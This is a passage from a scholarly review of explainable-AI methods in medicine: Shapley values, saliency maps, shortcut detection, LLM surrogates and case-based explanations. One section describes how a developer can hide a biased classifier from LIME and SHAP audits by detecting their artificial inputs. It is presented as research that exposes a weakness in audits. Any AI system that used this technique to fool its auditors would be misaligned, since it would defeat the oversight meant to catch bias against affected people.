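If all copies are weighted equally and complexity is not penalized, the best linear surrogate starts at 0.5%, adds 9 percentage points each for age and confusion, and adds nothing for oxygen. It gives her a risk of 18.5%, close to the true 20%. The zero for oxygen is correct for her because switching that finding never changes the risk in the table. But it would be wrong for a patient over 70 who is breathing fast, because low oxygen would raise that patient's total from 4 points to 5 and the risk from 8% to 20%.

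Shapley values come from game theory. The inputs join one at a time, each gets credit for the change in the prediction when it joins, and the credit is averaged over every possible order. For n inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T with i) − v(T) ]

where T runs over all sets of the other inputs and v(T) is the prediction when only the inputs in T are known. In the table, age adds 6 points if it joins before confusion and 12 if it joins afterwards, so its Shapley value is 9. Confusion also gets 9 and oxygen gets 0. The total is 18, exactly the difference between her risk of 20% and the starting risk of 2%.

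The 46 inputs of the pneumonia project can be combined into about 70 trillion sets, so SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, usually has to estimate the values from a sample of sets. It also needs a rule for leaving an input out, because most models cannot run with a value missing.

### Two answers for a copied input

The choice of rule can change the explanation. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with two binary inputs, where x₂ is always a copy of x₁. A hospital might record diabetes both in its list of diagnoses and in its billing data. The model outputs x₁ and does not use x₂. Half of all patients have the value 1, so the average output is 0.5. For a patient with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the output is 1, and the attributions to the two inputs must add up to the difference of 0.5.

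The conditional definition fills in a missing input using only patients who match the known inputs. The marginal definition uses all patients.

| Known inputs | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the conditional definition, whichever input joins first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25. Under the marginal definition, x₁ always adds 0.5 and x₂ adds nothing, so they get 0.5 and 0.

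Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal answer, because changing x₂ would not change the output. They point out that SHAP's developers defined its values conditionally and used the marginal calculation only as an approximation, which encouraged others to "improve" the approximation by making it more conditional. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) raises the opposing concern that marginal values may mislead when inputs are highly correlated, and proposes a third definition that uses knowledge of how the inputs cause one another. If diabetes damages a patient's kidneys, for example, diabetes also gets credit for its effect on the prediction through creatinine.

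An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses race needs the marginal version. The conditional version could attribute predictions to race even when the model uses only age and criminal history, which is the mistake Rudin found in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. But the marginal version runs the model on patients who do not exist, such as those with x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 0 used to calculate the 0.5 for "x₂ known".

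### Impossibility theorems

People usually want an attribution to show how the model would behave if an input changed, for example whether a slightly higher value would raise the predicted risk, or whether the model responds to that input at all. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that many attribution methods cannot reliably answer such questions.

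The main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. When a model is a sum of separate curves, a linear method gives each input the attribution it would get if its curve were the whole model. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

A model with one input shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose half of the training patients have the value 1, the other half have the value 9, and a new patient has the value 5. Three different models predict the following risks.

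| Value of the input | 1 | 4 | 5 (new patient) | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 19% | 20% | 21% | 15% |
| Model B | 15% | 21% | 20% | 19% | 5% |
| Model C | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |

All three models predict 20% for the new patient and an average of 10% for the training patients, so a complete method must give the input +10 percentage points in each. But a small increase in the input raises the predicted risk in model A, lowers it in model B and makes no difference in model C. The attribution depends on the models' predictions at input values of 1 and 9, far from the patient's own value.

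The general theorem makes two assumptions. The comparison values must include some outside the small range that the question is about. The family of possible models must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple straight pieces outside it, as ordinary neural networks can. Then any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour satisfies

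specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rule's chance of detecting the behaviour, and specificity is its chance of correctly ruling it out. Each is measured on the model for which the rule does worst. No such rule can beat tossing a coin, which gives 50% for both.

This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce the models it depends on, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. For a family of simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random, they proved that under certain conditions the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, none of them medical. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method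 was close to guessing on images. The image tests covered single pixels, whereas radiologists look at regions, so these tests are weaker evidence about heat maps than the tabular tests are about patient records.

Their medical example is a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials. Its researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. The theorem means that the Shapley values alone could not support this conclusion, though it does not show that the conclusion was false.

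The theorem leaves several things possible. Attributions work for linear models, and a gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. For other questions, an auditor can change the input many times and run the model each time. Suppose the output never changes faster than a known rate L. The chance of detecting an effect of size ε within a range δ after n runs is then

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs detect the effect of a single input 92% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten pixels of a watermark would need roughly 20,000 runs for over 90%, which is still practical for a computer, but the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

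*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It also gives a positive result for methods that credit groups of inputs instead of individual ones. This suggests that separate scores for "diabetes" and its copy in the billing data may be a bad idea whichever definition the software uses.

### A biased model built to look innocent

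Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can exploit the unrealistic cases that LIME and SHAP create. Their set-up has a biased model f, a harmless model ψ and a detector that separates real cases from artificial ones. The combined model is

e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) if it looks artificial

The detector was a random forest trained to distinguish real records from copies altered in the same way as LIME or SHAP alters them. The two were fairly easy to tell apart because LIME's random changes produce combinations of values that seldom occur in real data.

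In one test, on the records of 6,172 American defendants, the biased model f predicted high risk for every African-American defendant and low risk for everyone else. The harmless model used one or two meaningless inputs that the researchers had added. The combined model was designed to treat real defendants exactly as f did, but Slack and colleagues report that LIME and SHAP did not flag race as important for any defendant in the test set.

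None of their data came from medicine, and the attack takes deliberate effort. It matters most to a hospital or regulator that has to examine a secret commercial model, but even there a simple table of predictions by race would have exposed this model. Researchers have worked on defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025). Using only realistic cases is an obvious defence, but it moves the calculation towards the conditional definition, which gives credit to inputs the model ignores.

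### Randomising a network's weights

Nobody knows the correct heat map for a real network, so researchers have looked for minimum requirements that any faithful map should meet. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that replacing a network's trained weights with random ones destroys everything it has learned, so its heat maps should change. They randomised image networks one layer at a time, starting at the output, and compared the resulting maps with the originals.

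Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially, but guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, hardly changed. Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several layers were randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative values had gone. Some of these maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines in an image without using any information about the network.

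In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. Similarly, if a heat map of a CT scan stayed the same after the network was retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, arguing that the result depends on the task as well as the method. It describes custom tasks on which guided backpropagation and plain gradients do equally well. If an image shows one object on an empty background, for example, even a poor network may respond mostly to that object, so similar maps from good and poor networks could both be faithful. Failing the test is therefore less conclusive than it first appeared. Passing it also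 proves little, because a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent them.

### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight kinds of heat map on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. One dataset had outlines around air that had leaked from a lung (a pneumothorax), and the other had boxes around pneumonia. They scored how well the bright pixels matched the marked area, with 1 as a perfect score. They compared the heat maps with networks trained to find the area, and with a single map, the same for every patient, that averaged the areas marked in the training and validation images.

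| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat map (a smoothed form of integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of earlier marked areas | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat map (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to find the area | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Of the eight maps, only XRAI located disease significantly better than the average area, which is made without using the patient's image. XRAI scores whole regions of an image instead of single pixels.

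XRAI maps were the best at finding disease, but they failed the weight-randomisation test on both datasets and were among the least sensitive to what the network had learned. Guided backpropagation passed, although it had failed in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues. Arun and colleagues counted a pass if randomising the weights changed a map more than switching to a different X-ray did, so the result depends partly on the threshold and the images.

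They also trained the same type of network twice and compared the two sets of maps. On the pneumothorax images, the similarity was at most 0.643 for heat maps and 0.976 for the networks trained to find the area. This is a practical problem for a hospital that updates its model, because the maps may change even if the accuracy does not. But it does not prove that the maps are unfaithful, because two equally accurate models can rely on different things (the Rashomon effect), and faithful maps of them would then differ.

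Another study compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and three others marked the same images independently. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its average overlap with the first outlines was 24% lower than the second group's, and its brightest point landed inside the outline 29% less often. It did worst on small or irregular findings, and its overlap for lung lesions was 76% lower. Grad-CAM overlapped more than the radiologists did for consolidation, which often fills a large area of lung.

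The network recognised tubes, pacemakers and other devices with an AUROC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the map fell on the device only 36% of the time. Grad-CAM may have been too coarse to locate thin tubes, or the network may have recognised patients with devices by something else in the image, in which case a faithful map should miss the device. Overlap with a radiologist's outline cannot distinguish these explanations, because it measures agreement with the radiologist, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

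### Tests that remove or reveal parts of the image

Another way to test faithfulness is to hide or reveal the highlighted parts of an image and see how the prediction changes. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* did this with chest X-rays, keeping only the most highlighted parts of each image, varying the amount, and recording the network's score. A version of integrated gradients did best, at 0.735. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, below the 0.683 for randomly selected pixels. The researchers advise caution with this measure because it favoured different maps from the ones they thought looked most focused. They may be right, since a partly hidden X-ray is unlike anything in the training data, but the maps that look focused could also be less faithful.

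Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026) describes a more recent study in the journal *Diagnostics* that found the same split in cancer pathology. The researchers applied four methods to three networks, using a benchmark of 220,026 small images of lymph node tissue and 2,847 annotations by pathologists. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, matched the annotations best, with a mean overlap of 0.52 on one network. SHAP scored highest on faithfulness, at 0.61, as measured by how much the prediction changes when highlighted regions are altered. A version of LIME that needs less computation reached an overlap of 0.44.

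The reported figures show only that different tools did best on different tests, though Yesil Science describes this as a disagreement between tools over what matters most. It advises using Grad-CAM++ in daily work and keeping SHAP for audits. Pathologists would then get the map that best matches what they expect to see, while the map that better tracks the network would go to people who are not treating the patient. The study also found that more accurate networks had maps closer to the annotations, with a correlation of 0.81. This is encouraging, but three networks are very few for such a conclusion.

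### Planted shortcuts and COVID-19 X-rays

Researchers can plant a shortcut in the training data to get closer to knowing what a correct explanation should show. In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues added artefacts to training images so that the networks demonstrably relied on them. The explanations were of little help to someone who did not already know which artefact to look for, especially if it had no clear location, as with a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes highlighted an artefact that the network did not use.

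Heat maps have still helped researchers find shortcuts that nobody had planted deliberately. Zech and colleagues had a network that could identify a patient's hospital system from the X-ray, and their heat maps often highlighted the corners of the image, where technicians place metal markers.

The best-known example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and comparison X-rays from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on such data. The networks were very accurate on new images from the same collections but much less accurate on images from elsewhere.

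The heat maps often highlighted text markers and the edges of the image, outside the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues then used a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive, and the network also altered the markers. Finally, they swapped markers between X-rays and found that this changed the predictions.

The researchers learned from the external test that something was wrong, used the heat maps to guess the cause, and confirmed it with the edited images. Because they tested their guesses, the maps did not have to be right every time. The markers were also easy to notice, since they were visible objects in a place where no lung disease could be. A shortcut inside the lungs, such as a slight difference in contrast between two X-ray machines, would have been much harder to spot.

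### Surrogates for language models' medical predictions

A surrogate can also summarise how a large language model makes predictions across many patients. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts describing 20,000 invented patients, asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for a prediction about each, and fitted a regression to the answers. Newer versions have since replaced all three models.

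In one experiment, the language models estimated kidney function from age, sex, creatinine and race. An older medical formula multiplied its estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, but specialists have since dropped this adjustment. Han and colleagues fitted a regression of the same form to the models' answers and obtained these multipliers for Black patients.

| Source of the estimate | Multiplier |
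|---|---|
| Rejected 2009 formula | 1.159 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

If Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated a White patient's kidney function at 55, its estimate for an otherwise identical Black patient would be about 67. A value that stays below 60 is one of the criteria for chronic kidney disease, so the difference could delay a diagnosis.

Rudin's objection to ProPublica's surrogate for COMPAS is weaker here, because Han and colleagues assigned race to their invented patients at random, independently of everything else. A consistent difference between the answers for Black and White patients must therefore come from the mention of race in the prompt. Their method also resembles the repeated querying that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

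The surrogates are less trustworthy for other purposes. In a separate experiment on cardiovascular risk, the effect of waist-hip ratio was about nine times larger for Claude 3.5 Sonnet than for GPT-4, and slightly but not significantly negative for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A surrogate that fits a straight line may hide an effect that appears only in some patients. Han and colleagues also tested the surrogates on 357,113 people in the UK Biobank, where they predicted heart attacks and strokes slightly better than standard risk calculators. The researchers take this as support for interpreting the coefficients, but a surrogate can predict real outcomes well and still differ from the language model it imitates. They acknowledge that a language model may be biased even if this method finds no bias.

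### What a highlighted region leaves open

Even a perfectly faithful heat map shows only which parts of an image influenced a network's output, not which features in those parts mattered, as Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam pointed out in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). Suppose a map for pneumonia is brightest over part of a lung. The network may have responded to the cloudy area that a radiologist would notice, to the edge of the heart beside it, or to a texture that the X-ray machine produced. The map looks the same in all three cases, and doctors tend to assume that the network responded to what they would have noticed themselves.

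Ghassemi and colleagues concluded that explanations can help in studying a model's overall behavior but cannot justify an individual prediction. They recommended thorough validation of the model as the source of reassurance about individual patients.

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) criticise post-hoc explanations more generally. They say these explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", because doctors believe they understand the model better when they do not. They want regulators to focus on whether a system is safe and effective, and to ask for clinical trials where appropriate.

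In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply to seven such criticisms. They accept that explanations can be wrong and that people misuse them, but say this is true of many useful tools. Researchers often misunderstand p-values, for instance, and the usual remedy is better training. They also recommend simple transparent models whenever possible.

Their most specific reply is that the type of data matters. They agree with Ghassemi and colleagues about images, because a pixel has no meaning of its own, and when a doctor recognises a kidney shape in a bright region, nobody can tell whether the network detected the same shape. Health records are different because body mass index and glucose are meaningful on their own. If an explanation singles them out, a doctor may be able to judge whether the prediction makes sense.

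Cinà and colleagues also argue that explanations and trials can be used together. Trials are slow and expensive, and explanations could help developers discard implausible models before starting one. They add that doctors can report strange explanations for individual patients, which may reveal a fault in the model as a whole.

### Auditing a model and justifying one prediction

Part of the objection by Ghassemi and colleagues applies to images but not to records. A doctor who reads "glucose" knows which input the explanation refers to, whereas a highlighted patch of lung could mean several things. But named inputs don't make an explanation more faithful, because the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to records as well as images. A Shapley value of +10 percentage points for glucose is compatible with a model in which, near the patient's value, higher glucose raises the predicted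 risk, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

The charge of ersatz understanding is correct when a doctor takes a heat map or a Shapley value as the reason for a diagnosis. But the checkable statements that Rudin considers too incomplete give a doctor a small amount of real understanding. One such statement is that a patient's predicted risk would fall from 20% to 8% if the patient were not confused.

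Cinà and colleagues' defence holds up mostly as a case for auditing. An auditor can look at hundreds of explanations, notice that many highlight a marker, and remove the marker to see whether the predictions change. A misleading explanation wastes some of the auditor's time. The study of COVID-19 networks followed this pattern, and so would a hospital that collected doctors' reports of strange explanations and investigated them.

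A doctor treating a patient sees one explanation and usually has no time to test it. If the heat map highlights a hospital marker, the doctor has good reason to distrust the prediction and look again. If it highlights the lung, the doctor learns very little, because the network may have used something irrelevant in the same place, and the map may be wrong. Doctors are most likely to want a heat map for reassurance, which is the use that the computational evidence supports least. Experiments with doctors are needed to establish how heat maps affect their decisions.

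## Explaining a prediction by similar cases

One kind of post-hoc explanation shows the doctor other patients whom the network represents in a similar way. Lipton notes that doctors themselves often refer to case studies to support a planned treatment. A past case also has a known outcome and a medical record, which gives the doctor more to check than a heat map that highlights part of the patient's own image.

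### Nearest cases in the embedding

In 1999 Rich Caruana, who had worked on the pneumonia project, and four colleagues proposed this kind of explanation for a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, describe the method. The software runs every training patient through the trained network and stores the patient's embedding, which is the list of numbers that the network's hidden layer produces. It then does the same for the new patient and calculates the distance to each training patient:

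d(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₘ − bₘ)²)

Here a and b are the embeddings of two patients, and m is how many numbers each embedding contains. The doctor sees the training patients with the smallest distances.

Comparing the original inputs would work badly for images, because two X-rays of the same disease can differ in almost every pixel if one patient stood slightly further to the left. Training tends to make the hidden layers keep information that helps predict the outcome, so patients with similar embeddings may be alike in ways that matter for that outcome.

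The 1999 paper gave no detailed results and did not test the method on users. Keane and Kenny later checked 1,102 search results and found 21 distinct systems that paired a neural network with a case-retrieval program to explain the network's predictions. Fewer than five of the papers they examined had adequately tested whether the cases made a model easier for people to interpret.

Similar cases can help developers find bad training data. In one of Keane and Kenny's examples, a network classifies a handwritten 6 as a 0. The nearest training images also look like 6s but are labeled 0, which explains the mistake.

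### A near neighbour with the opposite prediction

The main flaw in the method is that the distance counts every number in the embedding equally, while the network's final layer may use some heavily and ignore others. Suppose an embedding has two numbers and the network predicts disease if the second is above 0, so the first has no effect on the prediction. A new patient with the embedding (5, 1) is compared with two training patients.

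| Training patient | Embedding | Prediction | Distance from new patient | Distance if the first number is divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, −0.5) | no disease | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | (9, 1) | disease | 4.0 | 0.4 |

The software would show patient A to explain the new patient's prediction of disease, although the network predicts that A is healthy. Patient B has exactly the same score as the new patient but is farther away. The choice of neighbour is also partly arbitrary, as the last column shows. Dividing the first number by 10 makes B the nearest case but changes no prediction, because the final layer ignores that number.

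One fix is to multiply each difference by the weight that the final layer gives to that number. The weights here are 0 and 1, so the distance to A stays at 1.5 and the distance to B falls to zero. When the final layer is a weighted sum, this guarantees that the nearest cases have similar scores. But it can match patients who have little else in common, so a doctor may not see why B is relevant.

Other researchers weighted the original inputs. Keane and Kenny describe work by a South Korean group, starting in 1999, that set each input to zero in turn and measured how much the network's prediction changed on average. Inputs that caused larger changes counted for more in the search for similar cases. In *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, Nugent and Cunningham (2005) worked on explanations for any opaque model, taking the weights from a linear surrogate fitted near the new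 case, much as LIME later did.

In the invented pneumonia score, the linear surrogate for the 78-year-old patient gave equal weight to age and new confusion and none to low oxygen. The software would therefore look for other patients over 70 with new confusion, whatever their oxygen level. The weights, and therefore the search, could differ for another patient.

*Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks Using Case-Based Reasoning* (2019) compared several ways of setting the weights by checking whether the retrieved cases matched the network's predictions. According to Keane and Kenny, weights from LIME were not appreciably better than weights that stayed the same for every case. Matching predictions is a reasonable minimum requirement, and the unweighted example above fails it. But a match does not show that the network treated two patients alike, because they can get the same prediction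 for different reasons.

### Influence functions

A patient in the training data can be very similar to a new patient without having affected the new patient's prediction. Influence functions estimate how the prediction would have changed if researchers had trained the model without a particular patient. Retraining the model without that patient would measure the change directly, but doing this for each of 100,000 patients would take 100,000 training runs.

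Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, explain the shortcut. In a slightly rearranged form, the estimate is

change in error for new patient ≈ (1/n) × ∇ℓ(new)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(old)

where n is the number of training patients. The term ∇ℓ(old) is the slope of the model's error on the training patient with respect to each parameter, so it measures how strongly that patient pulled on the parameters. H contains the curvature of the average training error, which determines how far the parameters would move without that pull. The term ∇ℓ(new) converts this movement into a change in the error for the new patient. If the new patient's outcome is unknown, software can use the slope of the predicted risk instead.

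This method can be tested on a one-parameter model that predicts the same length of stay for everyone. Suppose its training data are ten patients who stayed 5 days on average, including one who stayed 14 days. With half the squared difference as the error, the slope for that patient is 5 − 14 = −9 and the curvature is 1. The estimated effect of removing the patient is −9/10, which lowers the prediction from 5 days to 4.1. Retraining without the patient gives (50 − 14)/9 = 4.0 days, within 0.1 days of the estimate.

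Influence can differ a lot from similarity. If a model already predicts a training patient's outcome almost perfectly, that patient's slope and influence are both close to zero, even for a new patient with an identical record. Patients whose outcomes the model predicts badly tend to have more influence, and some of them are mislabeled. Influence functions are therefore better suited to cleaning training data than to showing a doctor comparable patients.

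The shortcut assumes that the training error forms a bowl, as it does in regularised logistic regression but not in deep networks. It had worked on a deep network in an earlier test, but that network had only 2,600 parameters, so Basu and colleagues tested a range of networks by comparing the estimated influences with the results of retraining. They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two methods rank the training cases in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

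On a small dataset of iris flowers, a network with one hidden layer reached a correlation of 0.97 when training penalised large weights, but only 0.508 without the penalty. In another test, widening the hidden layers from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also made the estimates worse. A six-layer image network did better, with consistently significant correlations for the most influential training images, as long as training included the penalty. The decline with size is a concern because all these networks are tiny compared with those used to read X-rays.

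Some of the disagreement may come from the retraining. Basu and colleagues found that even the retraining results were noisy on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs, so a low correlation there would not prove that the estimates were at fault. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues considered the cause of the fragility still unclear and re-examined the measures researchers use to validate the estimates.

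*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) describes another kind of fragility, in which a small change to the new image alters which training images appear influential. In the formula, such a change affects only ∇ℓ(new), but this term has one entry for every parameter and can shift considerably. In the paper's calculation for a simple network, the problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. A doctor might therefore see different patients listed as influential after a technician repeated the same X-ray.

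### Prototype networks

The methods described so far search for similar cases after training. A prototype network compares the input with stored cases as part of making its prediction, so its designers claim that it is transparent. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017) gives the example of a network that classifies a handwritten digit as a 3 because the digit is close to a typical 3. If the network is uncertain whether an image is a 4 or a 9, a reader should see prototypes of both.

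The mammogram network that Grote used as an example of built-in interpretability is of this kind. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) designed it to classify the edge, or margin, of a breast mass. A spiculated margin, which has thin spikes, suggests cancer more strongly than a smooth one. They thought a prediction of malignancy alone would be of little use, because doctors recommend a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above 2%.

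The network first turns the image into a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each with an embedding of 512 numbers. It then compares every cell with each prototype, using the score

s = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

where d is the squared distance between the two embeddings and ε is a small positive number. With ε = 0.0001, the score is 9.2 for an exact match, 0.7 at a squared distance of 1, and 0.1 at a squared distance of 10. The network averages the highest few scores for each prototype, combines these averages into a score for each type of margin, and uses the margin scores to predict malignancy. A radiologist can see which part of the mass resembled which prototype, and how much each resemblance counted.

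Barnett and colleagues had 1,136 images from 484 patients. They first tried an existing design, ProtoPNet, without changes. It had high validation accuracy but relied on parts of the mammogram unrelated to the margin. The team then asked a radiologist to mark the relevant parts of 30 images, and penalised the network during training if its prototypes responded elsewhere. It counts in favour of prototype networks that the problem was visible and that so few markings helped to correct it, but the case also shows that these networks can still learn shortcuts.

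A shorter paper by the team, *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021), reports that the network classified margins at least as well as an ordinary network of the same type. The network's AUROC for malignancy was 0.84 (95% interval 0.74 to 0.94), compared with 0.91 (0.85 to 0.97) for radiologists' estimates. The intervals overlap, and the network could use only the margin, so the comparison is weak evidence of how accurate a fuller prototype network could be.

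The network also agreed well with the physician who had labelled the margins. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 between physicians in earlier studies. The higher value does not mean that the network was more reliable than a physician, because the network had probably learned from the same person's labels and could have picked up that person's habits.

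### What looks similar to a network

Barnett and colleagues say that the reasoning shown to the radiologist is the reasoning the network uses. This is true of the last steps, where the network combines similarity scores. But the scores depend on a deep network's embeddings, which nobody can interpret, much as a concept bottleneck network depends on an opaque first stage. A radiologist who sees two similar-looking margins will assume that the network matched them because of that resemblance.

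In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption on three versions of ProtoPNet they had trained to recognise bird species. In one experiment, they started with a photograph in which the network had correctly matched a bird's head to a prototype of a head. They then changed the pixels by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, which people could not see. The network still identified the species correctly, but it now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher score.

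The researchers calculated these changes to mislead the network, so such changes do not happen by accident. Their other experiment was closer to ordinary practice. They compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, then tested the networks on compressed and original versions of the same photographs. For species with compressed training images, the similarity scores were much lower on the original versions, although the two versions looked almost the same to people. The networks had learned to use the compression, but people could not see this from the prototypes, which showed only birds.

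Hospitals also store images in different formats and use different machines. If a developer took images of cancers from one hospital and benign masses from another, a prototype network could match mammograms by their image compression while showing the radiologist two spiculated margins. Hoffmann and colleagues did not test medical images, but they suspect that noise in MRI and ultrasound could cause similar problems. They found that varying the training images and training on altered ones made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate.

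A prototype network is therefore more decomposable than an ordinary deep network, but it is only partly transparent. Researchers still need to test its prototypes as they test heat maps, for example by editing the feature that a prototype supposedly represents and checking whether the similarity score changes.

### Example images in a trial with physicians

Even an imperfect explanation could help doctors if it gave them something to check. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays and saw an AI diagnosis for nine of them. For three of those nine, the physician could also view a heat map, and another three came with four example images of the diagnosis the AI suggested. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the AI was right about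 two-thirds of them.

The table gives the share of correct diagnoses. The last column combines the other two in the proportions that the researchers used.

| What the physician saw | AI right | AI wrong | All X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| AI diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| AI diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% | 55% |

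Solomon and colleagues say the examples gave the highest overall accuracy, 70%, but that figure covers only the X-rays that the AI diagnosed correctly. On those X-rays, accuracy was 5 percentage points higher with the examples than with the AI diagnosis alone, and the 95% intervals extended about 12 points either side of each result. The experiment provides good evidence that a correct AI diagnosis helped, but very little evidence that the examples added anything.

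It also cannot show whether examples protect doctors from the AI's mistakes. Without any AI, the physicians correctly diagnosed only 24% of the X-rays that the AI got wrong, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Counting how often they gave the AI's wrong answer would have been more informative.

The software selected examples of the AI's suggested diagnosis rather than the training cases most similar to the patient's. If the AI wrongly suggested a collapsed lung, the physician saw X-rays of four real collapsed lungs. This was meant to let a careful reader notice that the patient's X-ray looked different, but nothing on the screen showed what the correct diagnosis would look like.

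### A system's record on similar cases

Software can report how often the AI was right about similar cases instead of showing the cases themselves. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared this with other kinds of information in an experiment with 272 people recruited online. The participants, who were not doctors, judged from details such as age, education and working hours whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Each judged 40 people and learned after each answer whether it was correct.

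The AI was a random forest that was right 80% of the time. The researchers trained a decision tree to predict its mistakes. Each leaf of the tree grouped people with similar details, and the screen showed the AI's accuracy for the relevant group, such as 82.5%, beside its overall accuracy.

| Information shown | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI suggestion | 79.0% |
| Suggestion and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
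| Suggestion and AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| Suggestion, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the people without AI. The researchers did not directly compare people shown the AI's record on similar cases with people shown its overall accuracy, so the study does not establish that the first helps and the second does not. Their scores differed by 1.9 percentage points, or less than one judgement in 40, which could easily be chance. The researchers had also recruited the group without AI separately. People shown the AI's confidence, which requires no similar cases, did at least as well as those shown its record on similar cases.

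The AI's record on similar people had a clearer effect on whether participants followed its advice. The researchers had chosen the AI's eight mistakes so that this record was low for four of them and misleadingly high for the other four. Seeing a low record made participants less likely to follow the wrong advice than people who saw only the suggestion (odds ratio about 0.55), while seeing a high record made them more likely to follow it (odds ratio 1.9).

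*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) applies these results to physicians and describes the record on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original figures do not support this. In those cases, the record misled more people than the suggestion alone. The confidence score misled even more, with odds 2.8 times as great, but the difference between the score and the record was not significant.

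*Engaging with AI* (2025) found no benefit from a related display, a visual summary of past performance. With it, people were slightly worse at following the AI when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong, though the difference was not significant. A local record is still promising for medicine, because a doctor can see from it how the model has performed on similar patients, which an overall AUROC does not show. But an effect of one or two judgements in 40, among people guessing incomes, may not carry over to physicians.

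### Choosing which cases to show

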